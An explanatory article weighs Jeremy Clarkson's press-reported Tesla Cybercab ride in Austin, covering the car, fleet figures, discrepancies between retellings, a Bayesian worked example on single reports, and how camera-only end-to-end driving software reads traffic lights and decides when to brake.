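# Jeremy Clarkson's Tesla Cybercab ride in Texas and the evidence on the car's safety

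## The Cybercab and Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas

In November 2026 the press picked up a *Sunday Times* column by Jeremy Clarkson, the British broadcaster and former *Top Gear* presenter. Clarkson wrote that a driverless Tesla taxi in Texas had run red lights, braked hard for obstacles that were not there and kept going when it reached his destination. The taxi, a Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals, so he could not take over. Tesla had opened Cybercab rides to the public only about two months before. This account is second-hand. *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* (Potter) summarised the column for Motor1.com, and *Jeremy Clarkson tries out the Tesla Cybercab in Texas* (Renesis, 2026) placed the ride in Austin.

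### The car

The Cybercab is a small, gold-coloured electric coupé that Tesla designed as a robotaxi, a self-driving taxi that passengers hail through an app. Tesla showed a prototype in October 2024, began production in 2026 and tested production cars on public roads in the second quarter of that year, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). As Tesla explains in its *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the doors swing outward and upward, a large touchscreen fills the middle of the dashboard, and passengers may take either of the two seats, since neither has a steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal in front of it. The car also has no side mirrors, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) for fire and rescue crews.

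Passengers can start and end a trip, but they cannot steer or choose how hard the car brakes. They touch "Start Ride" on the screen once they have buckled their seat belts and the doors have closed. To get out early, they touch "Pull Over" on the screen or in the phone app, and the car looks for a place to stop at the side of the road. A physical Stop button between the ceiling lights, which Tesla reserves for emergencies, does the same and also calls Tesla's support staff. Passengers can also pull the door lever. A light pull during the ride does not stop the car, but a full upward pull releases the door mechanically, and the car should then end the trip and stop in its lane as soon as it safely can. At high speed it may pull over instead. Tesla warns that using the lever this way can cause an accident, and tells passengers to do so only if they are in immediate danger or the car does not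 stop when asked.

The Cybercab has one set of driving controls, which passengers are not supposed to see. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* describes a virtual joystick on the touchscreen, which emergency crews can unlock by calling Tesla and showing a badge. Four days after the launch, a passenger posted that he had found the joystick already on the display and had tried to drive with it. In a document quoted by WardsAuto, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle safety regulator, describes the Cybercab narrowly, as lacking "permanently attached, conventional manual controls".

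Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. Two American rivals, Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, add radar and lidar, as Condon (2026) reported in *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’* for the Associated Press. Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching. Lidar does much the same with pulses of laser light and builds a three-dimensional map of the surfaces around the car. A camera records only a flat image, so software has to determine from one or more images, taken at different angles and moments, how far away things are and whether a dark patch on the road is a solid object or a shadow. In Condon's view, Tesla must still show that cameras alone are enough to drive city streets safely.

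### Driver assistance and automated driving

Tesla sells driver-assistance software and runs an automated driving system under nearly the same name, and much of the evidence about the Cybercab is easy to misread if the two are confused. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, with no human expected to watch.

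SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 system handles both, but at both levels the driver must supervise throughout. Level 3 lets the driver look away in some conditions, provided they take over when the system prompts them. A level 4 system needs no human to take over while it stays within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city. If something fails, it must bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A level 5 system would do the same without the restriction on conditions.

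FSD (Supervised), the "Full Self-Driving" package that Tesla offers to owners of its cars, is at level 2, although its English name suggests more automation. Tesla has told regulators that most of its cars have level 2 driver assistance, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Far Ahead of Tesla in Texas Robotaxi Registrations, State Tracker Shows*. In China, Tesla now calls the product "Tesla assisted driving", according to 刘 (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper article *特斯拉股东大会划重点*.

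Tesla declared its robotaxi software to be level 4 under Texas law on 28 May 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab Joins Texas AV Registry*, a post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. Texas asks companies to declare that capability but does not have anyone test it independently, as Particle.news' *Waymo Tops Texas Robotaxi Registrations as Tesla's Fleet Trails* explains. An SAE level describes what a system is for and who has to be ready to drive, not how well the system drives. Engineering Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals run at level 2, according to Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab First Responders Guide* (2026).

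Tesla tells passengers that the robotaxi service uses its Full Self-Driving (FSD) technology, so a report of FSD (Supervised) running a red light has some bearing on the Cybercab. But the report concerns related software in a different car, with a driver who could have braked. An owner's months of trouble-free driving with FSD (Supervised) are also limited evidence, because the owner may have corrected small errors without thinking much of them, and nobody in a Cybercab can do that.

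### From one city to eight

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with Model Ys, Tesla's five-seat crossover. Each car carried a safety monitor, a Tesla employee who could intervene if the car made a mistake and whom Condon calls a safety driver. The first public rides without a monitor followed on 22 January 2026. Tesla North's *Don’t Touch the Wheel* (2026) describes one of them, which a former Tesla engineer filmed. When the passenger tugged at the steering wheel, the screen displayed a message to leave it alone, and when he kept tugging, the car appeared to begin pulling over. The wheel had no effect on the steering. Passengers in an unmonitored Model Y were therefore already unable to take over, so the Cybercab differs less from the earlier service than its lack of a steering wheel suggests.

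Tesla removed the human monitors from its cars in stages. The Model Ys in Dallas did not start running around the clock with nobody from Tesla in the driver's seat until 11 November 2026, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

With the monitor gone, the only human who can help is a remote operator, a person outside the car who can talk to passengers, give the car guidance or, in some services, drive it. Tesla's support staff speak to passengers through the cabin's microphone and loudspeakers, and may also look through the cabin camera. After a collision they call the emergency services if nobody in the car answers, according to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*. Police and fire crews can ask them to immobilise a Cybercab. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said at the company's annual meeting on 3 December 2026 that staff currently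 move stuck vehicles remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). That could mean steering the car or only giving it a path to follow, which affects how much of the driving the software does.

Public rides in the Cybercab started in Austin on 3 September 2026. "It's open to the entire public," said Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work (Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin*). Passengers use the same app as before, and it sends either a Cybercab or a Model Y depending on which cars are free and how many people are travelling. By the next day NHTSA had opened an inquiry into Tesla's certification that the car meets federal safety standards. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in mid-September the Cybercabs still could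 not use highways.

At the time of the launch, Tesla's service covered Austin, Dallas and Houston in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Fort Worth and San Antonio joined in early November. In *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Kothari explains that the service is concentrated in Texas and Florida because they have fewer regulatory obstacles than other states. Tesla also carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but California's rules require a supervising driver in each car.

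Most of these cities had only Model Ys. Until the Cybercab reached Dallas, its second city, around 19 November, the public could ride in one only in Austin. This is consistent with Renesis's account that Clarkson took his ride in Austin.

In early December the service was still in eight cities, with Cybercabs in two of them. Tesla planned to bring the car to Miami before the end of the month, and Musk named Las Vegas and Arizona as the next markets. Tesla had begun inviting some customers to buy a Cybercab for private use, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the self-driving software, Liu reported. Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" in December. The software that would let an owner recover a stuck car was not finished.

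### How many cars there are

Published figures for the fleet range from a few dozen to well over a thousand, sometimes within the same week. Most come from fleet reports filed with the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. A state law that took effect on 28 May 2026 requires these reports, along with other safety disclosures, from companies that test or deploy driverless vehicles in Texas (Quartz, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) gave the first count, and Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) gives one of the latest. Other figures are estimates by independent tracking sites or the number of cars covered by NHTSA's inquiry, which comes from Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026).

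| Date (2026) | Number | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 42 | Tesla vehicles on the Texas register | Insurance Journal |
| 2 September | 420, of which 45 Cybercabs | Tesla vehicles on the Texas register | Xinhua |
| Early September | More than 200 | Tesla robotaxis running without safety monitors in six cities (a tracker's figure) | Condon |
| 4 September | About 1,000 | Cybercabs within the scope of NHTSA's inquiry | Insurance Journal |
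| Mid-November | About 1,300 | Vehicles of both models registered to Tesla's robotaxi company in Texas (trackers' estimate) | Potter |
| 17 November | 1,507, of which 773 Cybercabs | Tesla vehicles on the Texas register | IT之家 |
| 26 November | 1,107 | Cybercabs on the Texas register | Hale |

The widest gap is between the 45 Cybercabs on the register at launch and the thousand or so that NHTSA cited two days later. The register lists cars that Tesla has entered for driverless use in Texas. NHTSA was examining how Tesla certified the model, which concerns every Cybercab built, whether or not it is in use, so its figure is probably an estimate of how many Tesla had built. That is plausible because Tesla had 573 Cybercabs on the Texas register by late October and more than a thousand a month later.

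The mid-November figures differ only because of their dates. On the afternoon of 17 November, Tesla added a batch of 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y. Without that batch, the 1,507 that IT之家 reported would be 1,306, which matches the trackers' "about 1,300". Potter cautions that the trackers infer the split between the two models from patterns in the vehicle identification numbers, so their total is more reliable than their count for each model.

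A registered Cybercab is not necessarily in service. The register does not show where a vehicle will operate or whether it has carried a passenger, and Tesla did not disclose at the September launch how many Cybercabs were working. Tesla registered 285 of them on 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, which looks more like preparation for an expansion than all 285 starting work on a public holiday. According to Hale, riders had logged sightings of 518 different Cybercabs by that week, fewer than half of those registered. That is a minimum, since a car can carry passengers for weeks before anyone records its number, so the number in service was probably between 518 and the registered total. If Clarkson took his ride in the two or three weeks before the press picked up his column, the register then listed 573 Cybercabs, an unknown share of which were on the streets of Austin.

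In May, the register listed 577 Waymo vehicles in Texas and 42 Tesla vehicles. Tesla first passed Waymo on 10 November, lost the lead and regained it a week later, with 1,507 vehicles to Waymo's 1,321. Outside Texas, Waymo was well ahead when the Cybercab launched. Condon put its fleet at more than 4,000 driverless cars in 14 cities. Tesla plans to stop making its Cybertruck pickup at its Texas factory by late summer 2027 to make room for more Cybercabs. Musk has spoken of eventually having two million Cybercabs in the United States, but Kothari is somewhat sceptical because Tesla has often missed large targets.

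## What Clarkson reported, and what one ride can show

Clarkson booked two Cybercabs in Austin to write about them. The first never moved, and the second, by his account, drove past his destination. The fullest retelling is in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *تاكسي تسلا ذاتي القيادة يتمرد على إعلامي «توب غير» ويرفض التوقف* (2026), which took it from the American car site Autoblog. Potter tells the same story more briefly.

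### The two bookings

The first car stopped round the corner from the pickup point, and Clarkson had to walk to it, according to the Serbian article *Clarkson isprobao Teslin robotaksi* (2026). The car stayed where it was after he got in, although according to its digital assistant they were already on their way. Eventually a Tesla representative told him through the car's loudspeaker to cancel the ride and book another.

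A second Cybercab arrived a few minutes later. It moved off into traffic without trouble, and Clarkson found the way it coped with the vehicles around it reassuring. He passed the time talking to the assistant about Tottenham Hotspur, the London football club, to see how it handled a subject other than the journey.

Later in the ride, he wrote, the car ran red lights and braked sharply for obstacles that were not there, a fault known as phantom braking. At one point it met a self-driving shopping cart, presumably a delivery robot, and stopped without finding a way past. When it reached his destination, it kept going. The assistant said the car was looking for a safe place to pull over, but it passed several places that looked usable to Clarkson. He repeatedly asked it to stop and open the doors, with no result. The car stopped once, then moved off again before finally stopping and letting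 him out.

Clarkson was worried for about ten minutes in all. He was bothered most by the car not stopping and opening its doors, according to tportal's Croatian report *Jeremy Clarkson sjeo u Teslin robotaksi pa proživio neugodno iskustvo* (2026). He ended the column by saying that he admired Elon Musk's nerve and liked the look of the car, but would not use one if it came to London.

### Where the press reports differ

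At least seven outlets in six languages carried the story within a week, but all of them rely on one witness, Clarkson. The Serbian article credits Motor1, where Potter's summary appeared, and a Croatian news site. A Ukrainian report, Auto24's *Джеремі Кларксон протестував Tesla Cybercab* (2026), names *The Sunday Times* as its source, but its closing quotation translates Potter's wording. *Jeremy Clarkson zkoušel Teslu Cybercab* (2026), from the Czech site Novinky.cz, gives the same outline of two bookings that both ended in complications. Agreement among these reports shows that they describe the same column, and does not make the events in it any more likely to have happened.

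The accounts differ on when the car ran the red lights. In Potter's version, the second car drove normally at first, then ran the lights and braked for nothing before reaching the destination. Auto24 gives the same order, probably because it followed Potter. In Al Bayan's version, the ride went well until the car approached the destination, and then it ran the lights and braked for nothing. Al Bayan may have grouped the faults together without meaning to give their order. But if the order is right, the car ran the lights while driving around to find somewhere to stop, which probably involved a lot of turns at junctions. That matters because Texas allows some turns on a red light.

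It is also unclear which part of the ride the ten minutes covers. Potter links Clarkson's worry to the ride in general, while Al Bayan links it to the period when Clarkson could not get out of the car. The difference matters because a car that circles for ten minutes after reaching the destination has a more serious problem than one that overshoots by two or three minutes at the end of an unpleasant trip.

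Potter and Renesis both print Clarkson's closing verdict in quotation marks, but the wording differs, so at least one version is not verbatim. Renesis's version is longer and includes a joking nickname, "Mr Crikey", apparently for a human driver whom Clarkson would rather use. A journalist shortening the column is unlikely to have invented the nickname, so Renesis is probably closer to the original, and Potter's version looks like a paraphrase that somebody put in quotation marks. The two versions mean much the same thing, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of any sentence that the press attributes to Clarkson.

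Some reports also describe Clarkson as more worried than his quoted words suggest. Renesis quotes him as having been "a bit worried" while the car had "some kind of electronic hot flush". Potter describes him as "genuinely worried", the headline on Renesis's own article uses the phrase "serious anxiety", and Auto24 describes sincere fear. Only "a bit worried" is a direct quotation, though Clarkson may well have been understating his worry, as British humorists do.

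Renesis gives the number of lights as "a few", and the others give no figure. Al Bayan reports repeated requests to stop and open the doors, and tportal also says the car would not do either. Potter says only that Clarkson could not stop the ride.

### What the reports leave out

None of the reports gives a date for the ride. Public rides began on 3 September, and Al Bayan was relaying the column by Wednesday 11 November, so *The Sunday Times* probably printed it on 8 November at the latest. That leaves about nine weeks in which the ride could have taken place. Tesla can update the cars' driving software remotely at any time, so without a date nobody outside the company can say which version drove Clarkson's car or whether Tesla has changed it since.

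The reports also omit the pickup point, the destination, the junctions, the car's speed, whether it went straight through the red lights or turned, and whether anyone else had to brake. They include no video of the ride, and nobody has published the car's logs, which record what its sensors detected and what it did.

Clarkson's account also leaves unclear how he asked the car to stop. He wrote that there was nothing he could do, but the Cybercab has "Pull Over" and Stop buttons and a mechanical door release. Al Bayan points out that passengers can open the doors through the app, the screen or a button on the door, and that Clarkson does not explain why the car failed to respond. If he pressed the Stop button and the car drove on for several minutes, a safety control failed. If he only spoke to the assistant, his requests may never have reached the software that drives the car. There is some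 reason to suspect this, because the assistant was plainly wrong about whether the car in his first booking was moving.

It is also possible that he used the right button and the car worked as designed. "Pull Over" only starts a search for a stopping place, and the assistant had told him that the car was already searching. A passenger who wants to get out immediately would find it hard to tell whether the car was searching or had not responded.

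Neither Tesla nor Musk appears to have replied publicly to the column. The lack of a reply doesn't show that they accept Clarkson's account, since companies ignore most newspaper columns and a detailed rebuttal would have brought this one more readers. Tesla alone could settle much of the matter, because it should have records of both bookings and of its representative's conversation with Clarkson in the first car.

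### Clarkson as a witness

Clarkson has written about cars since the 1980s and used to be *The Sunday Times*' motoring correspondent. He has spent far more time than most passengers judging how cars behave, so he is unlikely to mistake ordinary braking for an emergency stop. But he also writes to entertain, and a smooth, punctual ride would have given him little to write about in his opinion column on the Cybercab. Renesis advises readers to be somewhat skeptical of everything he says.

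In 2008 Jeremy Clarkson tested Tesla's first car, the Roadster, for the BBC programme *Top Gear* and reviewed it harshly. Tesla sued for libel, and British courts rejected the case (Ruffo, 2021, *Has Jeremy Clarkson Tried To Please Tesla In This Model X Review?*). The legal battle lasted three years, according to Teslarati's *Tesla to debut on “The Grand Tour”*. Tesla's main complaint was that the film gave viewers the impression that a Roadster had run out of charge on the test track when it had not. The judges dismissed the claims because of what a reasonable viewer would take the film to mean, and because Tesla had little prospect of showing that the film had cost it a substantial sum. They did not rule on whether the film was fair, so Tesla's defeat does not prove that it was accurate. The dispute matters for the Cybercab column because it was about how far Clarkson will arrange events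 for effect.

Clarkson's later coverage of Tesla does not fit a simple grudge. On *The Grand Tour*, the Amazon series he made after leaving the BBC, he gave the Model X a largely positive review. Teslarati's *Clarkson reviews Tesla Model X after 10-year hiatus from the Roadster* reports that he liked, among other things, its acceleration and Summon, a feature that moves the car slowly in or out of a parking space with nobody at the wheel. Nedelea (2021), in *Jeremy Clarkson Doesn't Find Anything Bad With The Tesla Model X*, was surprised to find no criticism, given the history. Ruffo wondered whether Clarkson was trying to please the company. In a more recent column, according to GB News' *Jeremy Clarkson takes swipe at 'ridiculously expensive' Tesla cars*, Clarkson again mocked Tesla's prices and Musk, but expressed sympathy for the company's 125,000 employees and for owners who had bought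 their cars in good faith.

His record on self-driving cars is more of a problem. In November 2017, as the British government prepared to let companies test driverless cars on public roads, he wrote in *The Sunday Times* that he had recently driven a car with "a claim of autonomous capability" that made two mistakes in 50 miles on the M4 motorway. *The Independent* reported this as a warning that a driverless car could have killed him. The trade publication TransportXtra covered the reaction under the headline *Clarkson and Hammond ridiculed over driverless cars* (2017), referring to Philip Hammond, then the finance minister.

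Clarkson did not name the car. Cars on sale in Britain at that time offered driver assistance at most, so he was almost certainly behind a steering wheel and responsible for correcting the system's mistakes. Two errors in 50 miles would have been unpleasant but not astonishing in such a car, and they were very weak evidence about vehicles designed to drive without anyone watching. His own wording was fairly careful, and the press was responsible for describing the car as driverless. But in this column, as in the one about the Cybercab, he made an alarming claim about a machine's mistakes without giving the details needed to check it.

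According to tportal, Clarkson admitted that he had never been keen on driverless cars but had come to think they might make sense as taxis. His wariness is common. The Texas Tribune (2026), reporting on the Cybercab's launch, cites a February Pew Research Center survey in which seven in ten American adults were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with riding in a driverless car. A nervous passenger watches the road more closely than a relaxed one, but is also quicker to see danger in something harmless.

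Clarkson seems unlikely to have invented the story outright. Tesla could use its booking records to disprove a made-up ride, and he knows better than most journalists that the company is willing to sue. His story also includes details that add no drama, such as the uneventful start to the second ride. It seems much more likely that he exaggerated, compressed the timeline or misread some of what he saw.

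### Innocent explanations

"Ran a red light" can describe a legal manoeuvre as well as driving across a busy junction on red. Under the Texas Transportation Code, a steady yellow light only warns drivers that red is about to follow, so a car may lawfully enter the junction on yellow and still be crossing when the light changes. American signals usually hang on the far side of the junction, so a passenger in that car would see a red light ahead while still crossing. British drivers learn a stricter rule, which is to stop at amber unless they have already crossed the line or are so close to it that stopping might cause a collision.

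Texas also lets drivers turn right on red once they have stopped and given way to pedestrians and other traffic, unless a sign forbids it. They may also turn left on red from one one-way street into another, and central Austin has many one-way streets. In Britain, drivers may not turn either way on red unless a green arrow allows it. Clarkson has driven in the United States often enough that he probably knows the rule on right turns. The rule on left turns is less well known, and a visitor who saw a Cybercab turn left on red could easily think it had broken the law.

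These explanations are more plausible for one light than for several, and most plausible if Al Bayan has the order right and the car was going round the block. They cannot explain the car going straight through a light that had been red for some seconds. Another possibility is that the car turned right on red without stopping fully. That is an offence, and Clarkson would have been correct to say that the car ran the light, but it is usually less dangerous than driving straight across.

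Some of the other complaints may also have innocent explanations. When the car brakes and a passenger sees nothing ahead, it may be reacting to something its cameras detected in a direction he wasn't looking. An empty stretch of kerb may be a bus stop, a driveway or a fire lane. When the car stopped and then set off again, it may have been pausing for traffic, in which case it was right to keep the doors shut.

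The car's failure to let him out is harder to explain away. Clarkson knew where he wanted to go, and he could tell that the car had gone past it and was still driving minutes later. Even if every kerb it passed had been off limits, a taxi that needs that long to find somewhere to stop is not working properly. The first car's failure is clearer still, because it did not move and a Tesla representative had to step in. Clarkson could most easily have been mistaken about the red lights, which were the most dangerous failure he reported.

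### How much one report can shift the odds

If Clarkson is right that his Cybercab ran a red light, that proves the car can do so. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, which is what a passenger or a regulator needs to know. People tend to miss this distinction. O'Malley (2026) describes an example in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain ...*. In June 2026 a Waymo taxi collided with a motorbike while turning off the Old Kent Road in south London, and many people who saw a photograph of the scene online took it as conclusive proof that driverless cars are dangerous.

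A worked example shows how much one report can reveal about a car's safety. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for the Cybercab. Suppose a car is one of two types, and nobody knows which. The less safe type runs a red light on 1 ride in 100, and the safer type does so on 1 ride in 10,000. Someone picks one ride at random, and the passenger reports that the car ran a red light.

If passengers never make mistakes, one report is very strong evidence, because it is 100 times as likely to come from the careless car as from the careful one. Multiplying the odds before the report by this figure, called the likelihood ratio, gives the odds after it. Someone who thought the careful car nine times as likely as the careless one would start with odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance, that the car is careless. After the report, the odds would be 100 to 9, or a 92% chance.

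Passengers can also mistakenly report that the car ran a red light, perhaps because of a yellow light or a legal turn. If they do this on 1% of the rides in which it ran none, then over 10,000 rides the careless car gets 100 correct reports and 99 mistaken ones, or 199 in total. The careful car gets 1 correct report and about 100 mistaken ones, or about 101 in total. The ratio is now about 2 to 1, so the person who began at 10% should move only to about 18%.

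In general, if the careless car runs a light on a fraction *a* of its rides, the careful car on a fraction *b*, and a fraction *f* of clean rides leads to a mistaken report, then:

likelihood ratio = (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*) ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The result depends heavily on *f*:

| Clean rides that lead to a mistaken report | Reports per 10,000 rides, careless car | Reports per 10,000 rides, careful car | Likelihood ratio |
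|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 2 | 50 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 11 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 199 | 101 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,090 | 1,001 | 1.1 to 1 |

When an event is very rare, even good witnesses produce more false reports than true ones. A 1% error rate is 100 times the rate at which the careful car actually runs lights, so nearly all reports of that car running a light are mistakes.

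Nobody knows the right value of *f* for Clarkson. His experience lowers it, but his work as a humorist raises it. The several lights he reported shouldn't be counted as separate observations. If the chance of one mistake is 1 in 100, the chance of three is 1 in a million only if the mistakes are independent. A passenger who misunderstands the rule on turns will misread every such turn in the same way, and a humorist willing to exaggerate about one red light could as easily exaggerate about several. For the failure to stop at the destination, *f* must be much smaller, so that part of his account deserves more weight.

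The example also assumes that the ride was chosen at random, which Clarkson's was not. People are more likely to write about a bad ride than a dull one. Suppose that 100 people with large audiences each take one ride and write about it only if they think the car ran a red light, and that the public learns only that at least one such story has appeared. If the passengers are never mistaken, the chance of a story is 63% for the careless car and 1% for the careful one, a ratio of 64 to 1. With 1,000 passengers, a story is practically certain for the careless car and has a 10% chance for the careful one, so the ratio drops to about 10 to 1. If 1% of clean rides also produce mistaken reports, the ratio is only 1.4 to 1 for 100 passengers. For 1,000 it is almost exactly even, because a story would almost certainly appear whichever car was on the road.

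This applies to Clarkson only in part. He booked the rides to write about them, so he might have published a column even if both had gone well. But a column about a pleasant ride would probably not have reached readers in Arabic, Croatian and Ukrainian within the week. tportal attributed the attention to the fame of the writer and the car, and the red lights surely helped. Press readers saw the story after editors around the world had picked it out, and they do not know how many other journalists took a Cybercab that autumn and found nothing worth reporting.

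A phone recording that showed the signal, the stop line and the car's position would bring the chance of a mistake close to zero and, in the invented example, raise the ratio from 2 to 1 back towards 100 to 1. It would also show whether the car turned or went straight on. Tesla's logs could show what the car had detected when it braked, and which buttons Clarkson pressed and when. If they showed that he pressed Stop and the car carried on past safe places to stop, that would be a serious finding even from a single ride, because passengers depend on that button as a last resort.

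Neither would make the ride a randomly chosen one. Even a clear video of a Cybercab running a red light is one that somebody chose to post, and calculating a rate requires knowing how many rides had no such event.

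## How a driverless car handles red lights, false obstacles and stopping

No published source establishes why Clarkson's Cybercab behaved as he described. But Tesla has published manuals for passengers and emergency crews and has answered a US senator's questions about its remote staff. Its head of AI has also explained how the driving software works. These sources describe what the car should do when a light turns red or a passenger wants to get out. Working out how it might fail takes some inference, more for red lights than for doors.

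### Reading a traffic light

A car approaching a signal has to find it, read its colour, work out whether it applies to the car's own lane, and then stop or go. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model S manual, covers these steps for a driver-assistance feature much more limited than the robotaxi software. The feature slows for green lights as well as red ones and usually stops unless the driver presses the accelerator, so its rules for when to go are little help in understanding the Cybercab. But both systems depend on cameras, and most of the problems Tesla lists could affect any camera.

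A tree, a lorry, a steep hill or a sharp bend can hide a traffic light, and Tesla warns that the car may then ignore the junction. Stored maps help, but Tesla admits that even its latest ones leave out some lights. If a lorry blocks the view for a few seconds, the software has only the last colour it detected, and the light may have changed since.

Bright sun, heavy rain, fog and snow can all make a traffic light's colour harder to read. A low sun behind the signal may wash out all three lamps. Many LED signals flicker too quickly for people to notice, and a camera with a short exposure can photograph a lamp in the dark part of its cycle, when it looks switched off.

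A car that identifies the colour of every light correctly can still respond to the wrong one. Large junctions often have separate, side-by-side signals for traffic turning and traffic going straight on. The Model S feature does not stop for a light that it classifies as being over an adjacent lane or at an angle to the camera, so an error can make the car ignore the signal for its own lane. Tesla also warns that the feature is particularly unlikely to work properly at consecutive junctions very close together. One likely reason is that the camera captures both sets of lights at once, and the software may respond to a green light at the far junction when the near one is red.

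### Stopping on yellow

The choice to stop or go is hardest when the light turns yellow as the car approaches. Before the brakes come on, the car travels its speed *v* multiplied by the reaction delay *t*. It then needs a further distance that depends on the braking rate *a*:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

Tesla gives no figures for the Cybercab's delay or braking rate, so the numbers here are assumptions. Traffic engineers commonly allow a human driver a delay of one second and braking of about 3 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is firm but not alarming. At 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, that driver needs about 56 metres to stop, nearly 16 of them before braking begins. A computer that starts braking after 0.3 seconds, at the same rate, needs about 45. A driver who is slightly too close to stop must be able to reach the line before the light turns red, so the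 yellow should last about 3.6 seconds, the time it takes to cover 56 metres.

| Distance to the line when the light turns yellow | Braking needed after a 0.3-second delay | Braking needed after a 2-second delay | When the car crosses the line if it keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 3.5 m/s² | 14.1 m/s² | 1.0 s before red |
| 50 m | 2.7 m/s² | 6.5 m/s² | 0.4 s before red |
| 60 m | 2.2 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² | 0.2 s after red |
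| 70 m | 1.9 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² | 0.9 s after red |

Good tyres on a dry road allow braking at 8 or 9 m/s², so a car 40 metres away that takes two seconds to respond cannot stop in time, though it can still enter lawfully on yellow. The delay matters more at 60 metres, where a car that responds promptly can stop gently but a late one must brake sharply or cross just after the light has turned red. Slow recognition of a signal, perhaps because of glare, could therefore cause a red-light violation on one occasion and an abrupt stop on another. A passenger who was not watching the signal could easily mistake the abrupt stop for phantom braking.

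The car that starts 50 metres away and keeps going enters the junction before the light turns red. If the junction is 25 metres across, the light is red for the last 1.2 seconds of the crossing, but the crossing is still legal in Texas.

Tesla did not design the Model S feature to go through a red light, or through a yellow when there is "adequate distance to safely stop", but it does not define "adequate". If the designers accept braking of 4 m/s² instead of 3, the shortest distance from which the prompt car will stop falls from about 45 metres to about 35. The car then crosses on yellow less often but makes more uncomfortable stops.

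### One network or separate modules

Engineers can build software to make these judgements in two ways. A modular system divides the work between programs, such as one that identifies objects and signals and another that plans the car's path. The first might classify the light for the car's lane as red with 95% confidence, and the second would then apply a programmer's rule, such as never crossing the stop line on red.

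Many modular systems also use detailed maps that record where each signal hangs and which lanes it governs. The software can then check that spot for a lit lamp and slow the car if it doesn't find one. This makes it much easier to match lights to lanes, until a road crew moves the lanes or puts up temporary lights.

Tesla uses a single neural network, without maps of that kind or separate modules. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk at a computer-vision workshop, describes how the network takes in camera images, the route and the car's speed, and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. Engineers call this design "end to end". The network does not have to list the vehicles or lights around the car before acting. Engineers can prompt it to report on traffic lights, road edges or the three-dimensional shape of the scene, but only the steering and acceleration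 commands move the car.

This makes a mistake harder to trace. After a modular car runs a red light, an engineer can check whether the first program reported the wrong colour or the second broke the rule. When prompted, an end-to-end network might output "red" and still command the car to go, because the design does not guarantee that the two outputs agree. Elluswamy acknowledged that Tesla's earlier modular software was much easier to debug. His team can now prompt the network for a plain-language explanation of a decision, but the explanation is another output and may not describe what caused the car to move.

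The network could also learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of input is about two billion tokens, the small units into which the software divides data, which the network must reduce to roughly two, for steering and acceleration. With so many inputs, it can easily find patterns that usually hold, but for the wrong reason. For example, when the car in front drives through a junction, the light is usually green, so a network could learn to follow that car and give too little weight to the signal. This example is hypothetical, and Tesla has not said that its software does this.

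Elluswamy defended the single network by arguing that programmers cannot write down everything a good driver weighs up. He showed a Tesla crossing to the wrong side of an empty two-way road to avoid a puddle. A programmer would normally forbid that, and would struggle to put a number on how bad a puddle is compared with an oncoming lane. He also argued that separate modules lose information when they pass results to one another, particularly about how uncertain those results are. These arguments are good for cases like the puddle but weaker for red lights, where the law is fairly easy to write as a rule.

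Tesla can test a new version of the network on a past failure. Its engineers trained a second network to generate the video that all eight cameras would have recorded if the car had acted differently, and they use it to check whether the new version would avoid the original mistake. If Tesla kept the camera recordings from Clarkson's ride, it could run the same test for each of the lights he described.

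### Braking for nothing

Software can only estimate the probability that something solid is in the road, so designers have to choose how high that estimate must be before the car brakes. With a low threshold, the car brakes for nearly every real obstacle but also for many that aren't there. Raising the threshold makes the ride smoother, but the car misses more real obstacles.

If hitting an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as stopping hard for no reason, braking hard is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real obstacle is more than about 1 in 1,000. But a car that braked at exactly those odds would stop needlessly 999 times for every obstacle it avoided. Passengers would hate this, and each needless stop would risk a rear-end collision. A sensible designer would therefore have the car slow gently first while its cameras gather more images.

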